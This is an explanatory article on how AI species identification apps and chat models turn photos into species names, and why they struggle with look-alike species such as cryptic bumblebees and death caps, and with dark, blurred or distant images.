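# Why AI species identification from photos struggles with look-alike species and poor images

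## How an app turns a photo into a species name

Species identification apps let phone users photograph a plant, animal or fungus and see a short list of likely names within a second or two. The best-known app covering all kinds of life is run by iNaturalist, a US nonprofit that began in 2008 as a student project at Berkeley. It had about five million registered users at the end of 2025, and more than 4,000 research papers cite users' records. Pl@ntNet, from a group of French research institutes, names only plants, as does Flora Incognita, from the Technical University of Ilmenau and the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Germany. People also use general-purpose AI models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini to identify species in photos.

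The apps do worst with species that look nearly alike or that few people have photographed, and with dark, blurred or distant photos. Following one photo from the camera to the name helps show why.

A species is, roughly, a group of organisms that breed with one another, though biologists still argue over the exact definition. Closely related species make up a genus, and related genera make up a family. Biologists call a group at any level a taxon (plural taxa). The painted lady, a common orange and black butterfly, has the scientific name *Vanessa cardui*, where *Vanessa* is the genus and *cardui* identifies the species within it. The American lady, *Vanessa virginiensis*, belongs to the same genus. The small tortoiseshell, *Aglais urticae*, belongs to a different genus in the same family, the Nymphalidae.

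Suppose someone in Kraków, Poland, photographs a painted lady on a thistle, and the app can name only these three butterflies. Those three names are its label set, the fixed list that every answer must come from.

### From pixels to raw scores

The phone stores the photo as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. A 12-megapixel photo is therefore 36 million numbers. The app's classifier, a program that gives a score to every name on its list for a given image, takes in far fewer. iNaturalist's classifier needs a square image, as its staff explained in a comment under *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa*, so software crops the photo before the classifier runs. The software also shrinks the photo. A common input size for this kind of classifier is 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers, which is less than 1% of the original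 36 million.

The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple sums with adjustable multipliers called weights. The early layers combine neighbouring pixels and produce high outputs where the image has an edge or a patch of a particular colour. Later layers combine those outputs to detect larger patterns, such as a row of spots or the outline of a wing. By the end of the chain, the network has reduced the photo to a single list of numbers, often a couple of thousand long. Photos in which the network detects similar patterns get similar lists.

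The last step turns that list into a raw score for each name in the label set. The network has a separate set of weights for each name. It multiplies each number in the list by the matching weight and adds up the products to get the score. With 2,048 numbers per photo and more than 110,000 names, about as many as iNaturalist uses, this step alone needs some 230 million weights.

Say the Kraków photo gets a raw score of 3.0 for the American lady, 2.6 for the painted lady and 0.5 for the small tortoiseshell.

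### From raw scores to a ranked list

Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, so they are hard to read on their own. The standard way to turn them into shares that sum to one is a formula called softmax. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the share for name i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. For the three butterflies the bottom line of the fraction is 20.09 + 13.46 + 1.65 = 35.20, which gives:

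| Name | Raw score | exp(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lady | 3.0 | 20.09 | 57% |
| Painted lady | 2.6 | 13.46 | 38% |
| Small tortoiseshell | 0.5 | 1.65 | 5% |

The exponential makes every value positive and widens the gaps between them. A lead of 0.4 in raw score gives a share 1.5 times as large, and a lead of 2.5 gives one 12 times as large. The shares depend only on the gaps between the raw scores. If all three scores were 7 lower, as might happen with a photo that resembles none of the butterflies, softmax would still return 57%, 38% and 5%. That is one reason not to read the top share as a 57% chance that the butterfly is an American lady.

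An app can also add up the shares of related species. The two *Vanessa* species together hold 95%, and the family Nymphalidae holds all 100%. The app can therefore give a genus when no single species has a large enough share, even if its label set is a plain list without genera. iNaturalist once used such a list. In *AI training* (2018), a discussion on iNaturalist's mailing list, Scott Loarie, now the organisation's co-director, explained that the model of the time could handle only a flat set of classes, without nesting species inside genera and families.

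The app has ranked the wrong butterfly first, but the photo's location can correct that. In 2023 iNaturalist introduced the Geomodel, which predicts the species most likely to occur at a location, and iNaturalist uses it to weight the classifier's suggestions. Staff noted under Loarie (2024), *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*, that the two models cover the same taxa. By default, the list shows only taxa that both look similar and fit the location, according to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*. If none of the similar-looking taxa fits the location, the list shows them anyway. The American lady lives in the Americas and reaches Europe mostly as a rare stray, so in Kraków it should drop off the default list, leaving the painted lady first and the small tortoiseshell second.

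### From the list to a record

After the classifier lists possible names, the user can choose the top one, choose another, type a different name, or select a broader group such as "butterflies". iNaturalist saves the result as an observation, which is a record of one organism at one time and place, usually with a photo. Other users then add their own identifications based on the photo and any notes.

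A record with the required data normally becomes research grade, iNaturalist's status for records that enough users agree on, once they agree on a species. Research-grade records often go on to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international database that scientists use. Some records can never reach species level because their photos are blurred or do not show the feature needed to identify the species. iNaturalist explained what happens to these records in a December 2025 post on its blog (which also published Loarie, 2026, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*). Users can vote that the name the community has agreed on cannot be improved. If that name is more specific than a family, such as a genus, and the record otherwise qualifies, it becomes research grade at that level. If not, it moves to a lower status called casual.

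These records are also the material from which iNaturalist builds its next classifier.

### How training sets the scores

A training program sets the weights by running the network on millions of photos already labelled with the right name, comparing the network's shares with that name, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the right name's share. It is zero when that share is 1 and grows without limit as the share falls towards zero.

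Suppose the Kraków photo is in the training set with the label "painted lady". The painted lady's share should have been 1 but was 0.38, so the program pushes its raw score up in proportion to the difference, 0.62. The other two shares should have been 0, so the program pushes those scores down in proportion to the shares they got, 0.57 for the American lady and only 0.05 for the small tortoiseshell. It moves the scores by changing weights in the last step and in the layers before it. If the scores moved by those full amounts (real steps are far smaller), the painted lady's share would rise from 38% to 66%.

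Over many millions of such adjustments, the weights come to favour whatever separates one labelled group of photos from another. That may be a diagnostic feature, meaning a trait that separates a species from those most like it, or a typical background or camera angle. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* explains that its model learns the typical iNaturalist photo of a species, not the species itself. Those photos mostly show living things outdoors and are taken with phones and ordinary cameras, so the model will probably do badly on insects pinned in a museum drawer.

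Training a whole network is slow. Until 2022, iNaturalist did it for every release, allowing all the weights to change, according to its *New computer vision model*. The release that year covered over 60,000 taxa and used almost 30 million training photos. iNaturalist then switched to transfer learning, which reuses the visual patterns an earlier network has learned and mainly retrains the final part that produces the scores. Since version 2.1, in early 2023, the monthly models have been built from one slowly trained source model, according to iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa*. This makes frequent updates practical, but a newly added beetle presumably gets its scores largely from patterns the source model learned on other species.

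### Which species get in

A species needs at least 100 photos and 60 observations to enter iNaturalist's label set, and the training set takes no more than five photos from any one observation, according to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*. The observation minimum is often harder to meet. Twenty beetles photographed from five angles each make 100 photos but only 20 observations, so the species is not included.

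Meeting both numbers doesn't guarantee inclusion either. iNaturalist holds back some photos to check and test the model, and those must come from observations whose name the community has agreed on. Training photos need not be research grade, though observations whose name matches the community's get priority. Photos of captive animals and garden plants can also count if certain thresholds are met, as staff explained under iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa*. If no species in a genus or family qualifies, iNaturalist may pool the photos and train on the genus or family as a single label.

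Each species has one label for all its life stages. If a moth species qualifies for the model through photos of its adults, its few photos of pupae are included under the same label, though they may look like any other brown pupa, as users point out in the forum thread *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works*.

Version 2.27, released on January 7, 2026, had 112,613 taxa, up from 111,435 in the previous version and 55,000 in 2022, Loarie reported. It used data exported seven weeks earlier. Taxa also leave the model when biologists revise a name or users correct misidentifications. The forum thread on moths links to a spring 2026 release with over 1,400 new taxa, and iNaturalist (2026) listed another in its monthly notes on May 20 with over 1,300. Adding these to January's total gives roughly 115,000 taxa. Another model came out in July, but iNaturalist (2026) gives no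 total for it.

Not every user gets the newest species list. The live camera suggestions in iNaturalist's phone app come from a slightly simplified model stored on the phone. This model was version 2.20 until July 2026, when iNaturalist replaced it with a simplified version of 2.30. Seek, iNaturalist's separate app for families, moved to 2.20 only around the time the website got 2.27, according to iNaturalist (2026). A recently added species can therefore be missing from the live camera's suggestions but appear once the user uploads the same photo.

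### How the other apps differ

Pl@ntNet has a label set of more than 77,000 plant species. Like iNaturalist, it gets its training labels from users, but it gives more weight to votes from users who have correctly named many species. Flora Incognita relies more on specialists. Some of its training photos came through a companion app, Flora Capture, in which botanists check the names. Its label set, the smallest of the three, began with the flora of central Europe. It had about 4,800 species in 2021 and has since grown to well over 10,000.

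The bigger practical difference is how each app handles multiple photos. Flora Incognita prompts the user for particular views, such as the flower and then the leaf, and combines them. Pl@ntNet accepts several photos of one plant, and the user can mark each as flower, leaf, fruit or bark. iNaturalist appears to score one photo at a time, even when an observation has several. A user request on the iNaturalist forum to run the classifier on every photo was still open in December 2025.

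A painted lady and an American lady differ most clearly on the underside of the hindwing, where the painted lady has a row of small eyespots and the American lady has two large ones. Suppose the app scores a second photo of the Kraków butterfly, with its wings closed, as 88% painted lady, 10% American lady and 2% small tortoiseshell. Averaging these shares with those from the first photo, which is the simplest way to combine photos, puts the painted lady ahead by 63% to 33.5%, without using the map.

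Unlike all three apps, general-purpose models are trained on pictures together with text from many sources, rather than on checked photos of each species. One type, the vision-language model, learns to match images with ordinary language, so an ecologist could search all of iNaturalist for "American Robin eating a worm", an example from *INQUIRE-Search* (2025). Chat models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers piece by piece. They also use softmax, but it spreads the shares over fragments of words instead of species. A user can give them several photos, describe the place and the smell of the leaves, and ask for reasons. But chat models have no label set, so they can answer with a name that doesn't exist. They also give no ranked list of shares unless they write one out, and then they generate the percentages as text, like the rest of the answer.

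## Why look-alike species are hard to tell apart in a photo

The Kraków butterfly was hard to identify from the first photo but easy from the second, which showed the eyespots under its hindwing. If the second photo had been taken from across a meadow, the eyespots would have been only a few pixels wide, and the app might have done no better than with the first. Some pairs of species have no differences that a photo could show. The remedy depends on which of these problems a photo has.

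Sometimes the feature that separates two species is in the photo but small. Suppose a painted lady with closed wings measures 30 mm across and fills a tenth of the width of the frame. In a 12-megapixel photo about 4,000 pixels wide, a 2 mm eyespot is about 27 pixels wide. After the software shrinks the photo to 299 pixels wide, the eyespot is about two pixels wide. A better model can help, for instance by taking larger images or examining the wing separately.

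Sometimes two species differ in a feature that the photo does not show. James Common, a British naturalist who tested apps on ten fungi (Common, 2026, *The Best Fungi Identification Apps*), lists gill attachment, spore colour, bruising and microscopic details as features that an ordinary photo can miss. Birdwatchers separate the alder flycatcher from the willow flycatcher mainly by song. *LIFE 4 Pollinators’ platform*, an account of a citizen-science project, reports that experts could identify only 60% of 1,407 insect photos to species, though they could give a genus for most of the rest. The species-level figure was 85% for butterflies, 58% for bees and 22% for bee flies, though there were only 23 bee flies. A better model has little to work with in such photos, but a better photo, a sound recording or a microscope would help.

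Sometimes no outward feature reliably separates the species. Biologists call such species cryptic, and DNA can usually tell them apart even though a better model or photo can't.

These cases can be hard to tell apart because all three lead to the same wrong names. One check is to have specialists identify the actual animal or plant instead of the photo. If they get the name right, the photo was the problem. If they still disagree with the DNA, the species may be cryptic.

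### The best possible error

Even a visible difference between two species may be too small to identify every individual correctly. Suppose a trait such as wing length follows a bell curve in each species, with the same spread in both. The standard deviation measures that spread, and about two thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of their species' average. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.

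If the species are equally common, the best rule is to draw a line halfway between the averages and name each individual by the side it falls on. At the halfway point the two curves are equally high. Beyond it, the other species is always the better bet. An individual gets the wrong name when its trait lies more than d/2 standard deviations from its own species' average, in the direction of the other species. The share of individuals for which that happens is

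error = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations from its average. At d = 1 the error is 31%, and at d = 3 it is 7%. No classifier can beat that using this trait alone, however many photos it trains on, because some individuals of one species really do look like typical members of the other.

Combining several traits makes species easier to tell apart. If the traits vary independently within each species, their combined d is the square root of the sum of their squared d values, so two traits with d = 1 separate the species as well as one trait with d = 1.41, and nine separate them as well as one with d = 3. An experienced naturalist or a network can therefore identify a bird correctly without any single decisive mark. Traits that vary together, such as the length and width of the same patch of hair, add much less.

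Unequal numbers make matters worse for the rarer species. If there are 19 common individuals for every rare one, the best dividing line moves away from the common species' average by ln(19)/d standard deviations, because mistakes about the common species would happen 19 times as often if the line stayed put. At d = 1, the line is well beyond even the rare species' own average.

| Distance d | Error, equally common | Top-1 accuracy, 19 to 1 | Rare individuals named correctly, 19 to 1 |
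|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 16% | 96% | 32% |
| 3 | 7% | 98% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 99% | 90% |

If two species have no visible difference (d = 0) and 95% of the photos show the common one, a classifier that always gives the common name scores 95% but misses every rare individual. A modest visible difference barely changes this. Anyone who wants to know whether an app can find a rare look-alike needs its accuracy on that species, because the overall figure hides these misses.

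If two species look identical and 95% of their training photos show the common one, the training error is lowest when the network gives every such photo a 95% share for the common name and 5% for the rare one. Those shares are sensible, but they put the common name first every time.

### Three bumblebees under one name

The white-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus lucorum*, is one of the most common bumblebees in northern Europe. Genetic and chemical evidence indicates that the name covered three species: *B. lucorum*, *B. cryptarum* and *B. magnus*. Naturalists have long accepted that the workers are very hard to tell apart. The queens were thought to be easier to tell apart by details in the yellow collar of hair behind the head.

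Carolan, Murray and colleagues (2012), in *Colour Patterns Do Not Diagnose Species*, tested this on 67 queens from Ireland, Orkney, Denmark and Finland. They read 642 letters of DNA from each queen, part of a gene that biologists use as a "barcode" for animal species. The queens fell into three clear groups. The DNA differed by at most 0.4% on average within a group and by 3.3% to 4.4% between groups. They then checked the queens for the features described in field guides.

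| Feature of the queen | Supposed to mark | *B. cryptarum* | *B. lucorum* | *B. magnus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black S-shape on the side of the collar | *B. cryptarum* | 14 of 22 | 1 of 16 | 4 of 27 |
| Black hairs scattered in the collar | *B. cryptarum* | 16 of 23 | 4 of 16 | 9 of 27 |
| Collar runs on beneath the wing base | *B. magnus* | 5 of 23 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 27 |

If the three species were equally common, a queen with the S-shape would be *B. cryptarum* about three times in four. About a third of *B. cryptarum* queens have no S-shape.

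The most useful trait was how far the collar extends below the wing base. It averaged 0.85 mm in *B. lucorum*, 1.55 mm in *B. cryptarum* and 2.56 mm in *B. magnus*, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 mm in each. Species accounted for 75% of the variation in this length, and the averages clearly differ, but the species overlap too much for the length to identify a queen reliably. The averages for *B. lucorum* and *B. cryptarum* are 1.7 standard deviations apart (d = 1.7), so if the lengths follow bell curves, the lowest possible error is 20%. For *B. cryptarum* and *B. magnus*, d is 2.5 and the lowest possible error is 10%. With all three species equally common, the best pair of dividing lines would misname about one queen in five. These figures are for collected specimens measured with electronic calipers, and the collar would be harder to measure in a phone photo of a bee on a flower.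 Adding the collar's width did not solve the problem, because the species overlapped in the combination too.

All five Danish *B. cryptarum* queens had the S-shape, and none of the other nine Danish queens did. But in Ireland, only four of seven *B. cryptarum* had it, and so did four of 22 *B. magnus*. The Danish collector had already identified the queens by eye and picked representative ones, which partly explains the perfect match.

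The same thing can happen in a photo collection. If users label their queens by the S-shape, a classifier trained on those labels will learn the S-shape. It will then appear to work on test photos labeled by the same users, but its score would measure agreement with the field guides, not with the DNA.

Carolan and colleagues measured only the features that people already used, so their study does not rule out other outward differences. Perhaps a neural network could tell the species apart by combining dozens of weaker traits. To find out, researchers could train one on photos of queens already identified by DNA, then test it on queens from other places. DNA barcodes separated *B. lucorum* from *B. cryptarum* with no ambiguous individuals in *The value of twinned pollinator-pollen metabarcoding*, a UK study of which flowers bumblebees visit.

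### The death cap and its edible look-alikes

The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, has good diagnostic features, but many photos don't show them. Austin Health (2023), a hospital service in Melbourne, lists white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup at the base of the stem. The cap can be whitish, yellow, pale brown or green, so its colour is little help in identifying the species. A photo from above shows only the cap. The gills are underneath, the ring may have fallen off, and the cup is often hidden by soil or leaf litter. A picker who cuts the stem leaves the cup in the ground.

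*Diagnosis and Management of Amanita Phalloides Toxicity*, a medical case report, lists the edible paddy straw mushroom, *Volvariella volvacea*, as a species often confused with the death cap, *Amanita phalloides*. *Malicious Mushrooms* adds the Caesar's mushroom. The straw mushroom and the death cap both have a cup at the base of the stem, so a photo of the base isn't enough to tell them apart. To identify a straw mushroom, the user also has to show that it has no ring and that its mature gills are pink. When young, both species are egg-shaped and wrapped in a skin, and no one can photograph the gills until the mushroom is cut open.

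Misidentifying a mushroom can be fatal. Mushrooms with amatoxin, the poison in the death cap, cause about 95% of deaths from mushroom poisoning worldwide, and a single death cap often contains a lethal dose. One case report describes a 59-year-old man who came to hospital with vomiting and diarrhoea after eating a fish and vegetable curry that had tasted "off". Doctors worked out the cause only after interviewing him several times.

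Apps have probably become better at telling look-alike species apart, though the tests are hard to compare. In 2023, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* reported a trial of three apps on 78 specimens from poisons-centre cases. Picture Mushroom named 49% correctly, and Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each named 35%, but the margins of error were so wide that the ranking means little. Mushroom Identificator did best on death caps, recognising 67%, compared with 60% for Picture Mushroom and 27% for iNaturalist. Picture Mushroom also mistook other mushrooms for death caps twice, and iNaturalist did so once. Those errors would at most lead someone to throw away an edible mushroom. The toxicologists who ran the test had also been seeing more poisonings after an app misidentified a mushroom.

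A 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* in the regional newspaper Sentinel-Times. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom.

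Even the best of these results is far too poor for deciding what to eat. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a 2026 medical review, warns that an app's answer may also falsely reassure people who already feel ill, so they see a doctor later. It notes that ANSES, the French food safety agency, advises against eating any mushroom that only an app has identified. Users can prevent some errors by digging up the whole mushroom and photographing the gills, stem and base separately. But experienced foragers also use smell, touch and knowledge of what grows locally, according to a 2024 report on mushroom apps by Public Citizen, a US consumer group.

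### Why a network misses what the photo does show

Small features also get lost, apart from any shrinking of the photo, because they help with so few identifications. Most pairs among the more than 110,000 names differ in overall shape and colour, so those patterns are useful for nearly every photo. The shape of a tail tip may matter for only two or three species, and only in photos that show it. Training adjusts the network most on pairs it confuses, as with the two butterflies, but the network may still learn the background more easily than the tail.

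In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on increasingly similar choices, using about a million questions built from 13 existing image collections. For bird photos, they report detailed results for InternVL3, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It chose the right class, such as birds or insects, 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 91% between genera, such as an albatross and a gull, and to 61% between species of one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross. On yes-or-no questions at this last level, it scored 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Other models' accuracy declined in a similar way.

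The same model's accuracy varied across a bird's features. It got eye colour right 85% of the time and bill length 71%, but wing shape only 23% and tail shape 10%. A model that cannot identify the shape of a tail is unlikely to use it to tell two albatrosses apart. Weaknesses also vary between models: InternVL3 did worse on patterns than on size, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on size than on patterns.

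Some accuracy is lost after the network has processed the image. Yu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier directly on the lists of numbers that such models produce for each photo. On a standard set of 200 bird species, it reached 92% accuracy, close to the 93% of the best specialised system. When the models answered in words, they reached 86%, even after extra training on this kind of image. The numbers evidently contain much of the information that separates the species, but the model fails to connect some of it with the right name.

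Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, found the same decline in accuracy across ten groups of organisms. They tested 18 models with freely available weights, and accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum (a very broad group, such as molluscs) to 12% for the scientific name. The best of the 18 got 27% of scientific names right, while BioCLIP-2, a model built for biology, got 54%. Larger models improved mostly on the broad groups, which smaller models already identified fairly well. The tests did not include the strongest commercial models, which presumably do better.

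*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted, 2026) examines how a network groups animal photos without being given species names. The researchers used photos of 30 mammal and 30 bird species from camera traps, which are unattended cameras triggered by movement or heat. Software cropped each photo to the animal, and an ecologist checked the results. In each run, the researchers drew 200 photos per species, passed them through a network that had learned from unlabelled images, and used another program to sort the resulting lists of numbers into clusters.

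This worked remarkably well. If each cluster takes the name of its commonest species, 94.6% of the clustered photos get the right name. Half of the 60 species formed a single, almost pure cluster each. The failures were mostly look-alikes:

| Species | Shared clusters with | Share of cluster-mates from the same species, average photo |
|---|---|---|
| Takahē | Australasian swamphen | 58% |
| Australasian swamphen | Takahē | 58% |
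| Wolf | Black-backed jackal | 63% |
| Black-backed jackal | Wolf | 64% |
| American black bear | Sun bear | 81% |
| Sun bear | American black bear | 82% |

The two species in each of these pairs differ visibly. A wolf weighs several times as much as a jackal, and the takahē, a flightless New Zealand bird, far outweighs the swamphen. But cropping a photo to the animal removes most of the evidence of size. Infrared photos taken at night also lack colour, which leaves little more than an outline. Even so, the two species in a shared cluster tended to fall in different parts of it, so the network's output did reflect some difference between them. Training with labels could probably make that difference clearer.

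People have trouble with such pairs too. Markoff and colleagues cite a study in which experts disagreed on 39% of photos of two lynx species, the bobcat and the Canada lynx. They also cite a reply showing that even non-experts could consistently tell the two apart after some training, when they had several photos from each visit by an animal. A single photo often did not show the difference clearly enough.

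The clustering also shows how much a network picks up besides the species. When the researchers used settings that produced more and smaller clusters, wolves in snow formed their own group in all ten runs, with photos from 31 camera locations. Wolves photographed in infrared, dromedary legs, and female and young kudu lying down each formed a group too. One of the researchers inspected 643 of these small clusters. In 165 of them the photos shared something biological, such as age or sex, and in 128 they shared the type of image, the scene or the viewpoint. These patterns are harmless in a sorting tool, but a classifier that builds on similar lists of numbers can start to associate snow with wolves if most of its wolf photos show snow.

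Rayeed and colleagues tested how far appearance can mislead a model, using individual animals instead of species. They showed each model two photos and asked whether they showed the same animal. In the hardest set, different animals looked alike in pose, lighting and background, while photos of the same animal looked as different as possible. Only the markings, such as a leopard's spots, could be used to tell whether the animal was the same. 17 of the 18 models did worse than guessing, so they were mostly judging by the photo's overall look.

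### Checking photo identifications against DNA

If species labels come only from photos, a mistake that everyone makes will go unnoticed. DNA provides an outside check, and a few recent studies have used it at scale. For *Improving taxonomic resolution, biomass and abundance assessments of aquatic invertebrates*, Rehsen, Honka and colleagues (2026) collected young mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies from an experiment beside a German river. They dropped each insect into a small ethanol-filled chamber, where two cameras photographed it as it sank, and then identified it from its DNA barcode. The final set had 743 insects of 14 species and more than 146,000 images.

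A network trained on these images put 98.9% of the insects in the right order (mayfly, stonefly or caddisfly) and gave 86.0% the right species. This is limited evidence that it can separate look-alikes, because the 14 species belong to 13 genera. Only the mayflies *Baetis rhodani* and *Baetis vernus* share a genus, and the network had difficulty separating them. The researchers suspect that image size was part of the reason. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels at a common scale, which kept larger insects larger but left the smallest as a few pixels in a lot of background. If they are right, a better model might well separate the two mayflies.

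To check the DNA barcodes, a specialist also re-examined the 100 insects on which the network and the barcode differed most often, the six rarest species, and 100 other insects picked at random. That led to three corrections and four exclusions, so the barcode was nearly always right.

DNA barcodes can't always settle which look-alike species an insect belongs to. The 2025 study *Syrphid Diversity in Sweet Alyssum Flower Strips in Quebec's Lettuce Fields* examined 82 hoverflies from a group of species that are hard to separate by eye. The researchers could not confidently assign a species to 90% of the sequences, and the two main reference databases often disagreed. The researchers left the flies identified only as a group. For such insects, a barcode can't confirm whether a photo classifier named the right species.

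The closest thing to a model that can separate species experts can't was built for freshwater snails. In *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age*, Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) studied 20 species of *Radomaniola*, snails 2 to 4 mm long that live in springs and streams in the Balkans. Their shells look so alike that taxonomists rely on DNA and dissection. The researchers had 697 snails, gathered over 18 years, and trained a network on a photo and six measurements of each shell, plus a few facts about the site, such as the country.

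For snails from sites already in the training set, the best version of the network had an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a species' snails that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species, averaged here over all species. The network used no DNA or dissection of the snail it was identifying, and a specialist would not normally try to identify the species from the shell alone.

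Each site, however, had only one species, so a program that recognised the spring could name the snail without using its appearance. When the researchers gave a simple program only coordinates, temperature, rainfall and elevation, it was right every time. They removed those clues and the photo backgrounds, and evened out the size and angle of the shells. The shells still revealed the site, since snails from one spring resemble each other more than they resemble members of their own species elsewhere. The network's internal representations of the photos formed about as many clusters as there were sites, not species.

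The researchers held back whole sites for testing. The score of a version that used the photos and measurements fell from 0.86 to 0.14. The right species was still among its top three guesses 71% of the time, which would help a taxonomist with a shortlist. Then they added correctly identified snails from the new site to the training set, a few at a time. For *R. curta*, which the network already had from four other sites, one snail was enough for good results. *R. kephalovrissonia*, which it had from only one other site, needed up to five. Someone would still have to dissect or sequence those first few snails from every new spring.

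## What low light, blur and distance do to an identification

A photo of a deer at dusk or a sedge blowing in the wind can lose the feature that identifies the species before the classifier runs. Some of the detail never reaches the camera's sensor. Some is recorded but then lost when software removes noise from the photo, compresses it or shrinks it, and a user can often get that part back.

### How a photo loses detail

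Light arrives as separate particles called photons, and each pixel on a sensor in effect counts them. Chance makes the count vary. A pixel that should receive N photons typically ends up about √N above or below that number, so the ratio of signal to noise is

N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Under a dense forest canopy, with perhaps a hundredth of the light, the same exposure gives it 100 photons and a ratio of 10. Sensors also add some noise, which makes dark photos even worse.

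Low light hides small markings before large ones. Suppose two patches on a bird's wing differ in brightness by 5%. In good light, a pixel in one patch counts about 10,000 photons and a pixel in the other about 9,500. The difference of 500 is 3.6 times its typical random error, which is √19,500, or about 140. Under a forest canopy, the counts are 100 and 95, and the difference of 5 is only about a third of the random error of 14. Averaging 100 pixels in each patch raises the ratio to 3.6 again. A broad wing patch can therefore stay visible in dim light when a two-pixel-wide ring around the eye is lost in the noise.

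A longer exposure collects more light but smears anything that moves. The painted lady that filled a tenth of the frame was 400 pixels wide in the original photo, or about 13 pixels per millimetre. If its thistle sways at 10 cm per second and the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the butterfly moves 2 mm, which smears every point over 27 pixels, the full width of one eyespot. An exposure of a thousandth of a second cuts the smear to about one pixel but collects only a twentieth of the light, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 4.5.

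Phones then clean up the speckle automatically. The simplest method replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours. Averaging over blocks of three by three pixels cuts the noise to a third, but also blurs anything narrower than the block, such as the hairs on a stem. Cleverer methods smooth the flat areas and keep strong edges, but they can erase a faint hair because it looks much like a row of speckles in a noisy photo.

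Compression also removes detail. The JPEG format, which many phones and websites use, divides a photo into blocks of eight by eight pixels and stores the finest variation within each block coarsely or not at all. It also usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The loss is very small in a high-quality file but may be large in a copy sent through a messaging app.

Most camera traps use infrared light at night, which produces images without colour, so a reddish coat and a greyish one can look the same. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes a model for detecting British mammals, reports occasional confusion between roe deer and red deer. The two have similar outlines and coat tones, and they are easiest to confuse at a distance and under infrared.

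Distance can matter more than darkness. In *ShadowWolf* (2025), a wolf detector generally did better on 334 night-time images than on 806 daytime ones. The camera's infrared light reached 15 metres at most, so any wolf visible at night was close. In the daytime images, people had also marked distant wolves, which are easier to spot when looking through a whole series of images, and the detector struggled with those.

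An animal's width in pixels halves each time its distance doubles. Shrinking the photo for the classifier reduces it further. An animal 200 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide photo is about 15 pixels wide once the photo's width is reduced to 299 pixels.

| Share of frame width | Animal's width in the original | Animal's width after shrinking | Width of a mark a tenth as wide as the animal, after shrinking |
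|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 pixels | 150 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 20% | 800 pixels | 60 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 5% | 200 pixels | 15 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| 1% | 40 pixels | 3 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

Cropping the photo to the animal before shrinking it gives the classifier more pixels of the animal. If the animal spans 5% of the photo's width, cropping first makes its distinguishing mark about 20 pixels wide instead of one or two. If the animal spans 1%, even a perfect crop is only 40 pixels wide, and the mark is four pixels wide in the original.

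### Plants as they come: the Alberta study

People who test plant apps often photograph good specimens, which makes the apps look more accurate than they are. In *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026) took that choice away from the photographers. They laid out 54 plots of 0.8 square metres, half in dry grassland and half in forest, at six sites in Alberta, Canada. In May and July 2023, two botanists surveyed the plots and marked individual plants. A second team photographed the marked plants with phones, from several angles and sometimes through a macro lens, so the apps and the botanists identified the same individuals.

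The team ended up with 5,291 photos of 119 species and at least one voucher specimen, a preserved plant for later checking, of each. Laboratory work refined about 11% of the botanists' field identifications, which gives some idea of how hard the plants were to identify. The researchers merged species that they thought nobody could tell apart in a field photo, so the apps weren't marked wrong for confusing them.

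The researchers ran each photo separately through Flora Incognita in March 2024 and iNaturalist in August 2024, and counted only each app's top suggestion. Flora Incognita identified the correct species in 79.2% of photos and iNaturalist in 66.5%. At the genus level, the figures were 88.4% and 73.7%. Neither app reached the 90% to 95% accuracy that the researchers took as the standard for experts surveying plots.

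The counting slightly favoured Flora Incognita. The researchers dropped 209 photos for which its top score was below 0.2, because the app would not have shown a name for them. Counting those photos as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 76%, still well ahead. iNaturalist applies its own cut-offs before it returns any scores, so the researchers dropped no photos for it.

The apps identified grasses, sedges and rushes far less accurately than other plants. Flora Incognita correctly named 53.3% of those photos, compared with 84% to 87% for herbs, shrubs and trees, and iNaturalist named 31.9%, compared with 71% to 79%. Accuracy was lowest for the sedge *Carex inops*, at 11% and 5% respectively. Four of the six *Carex* species were below 60% in both apps.

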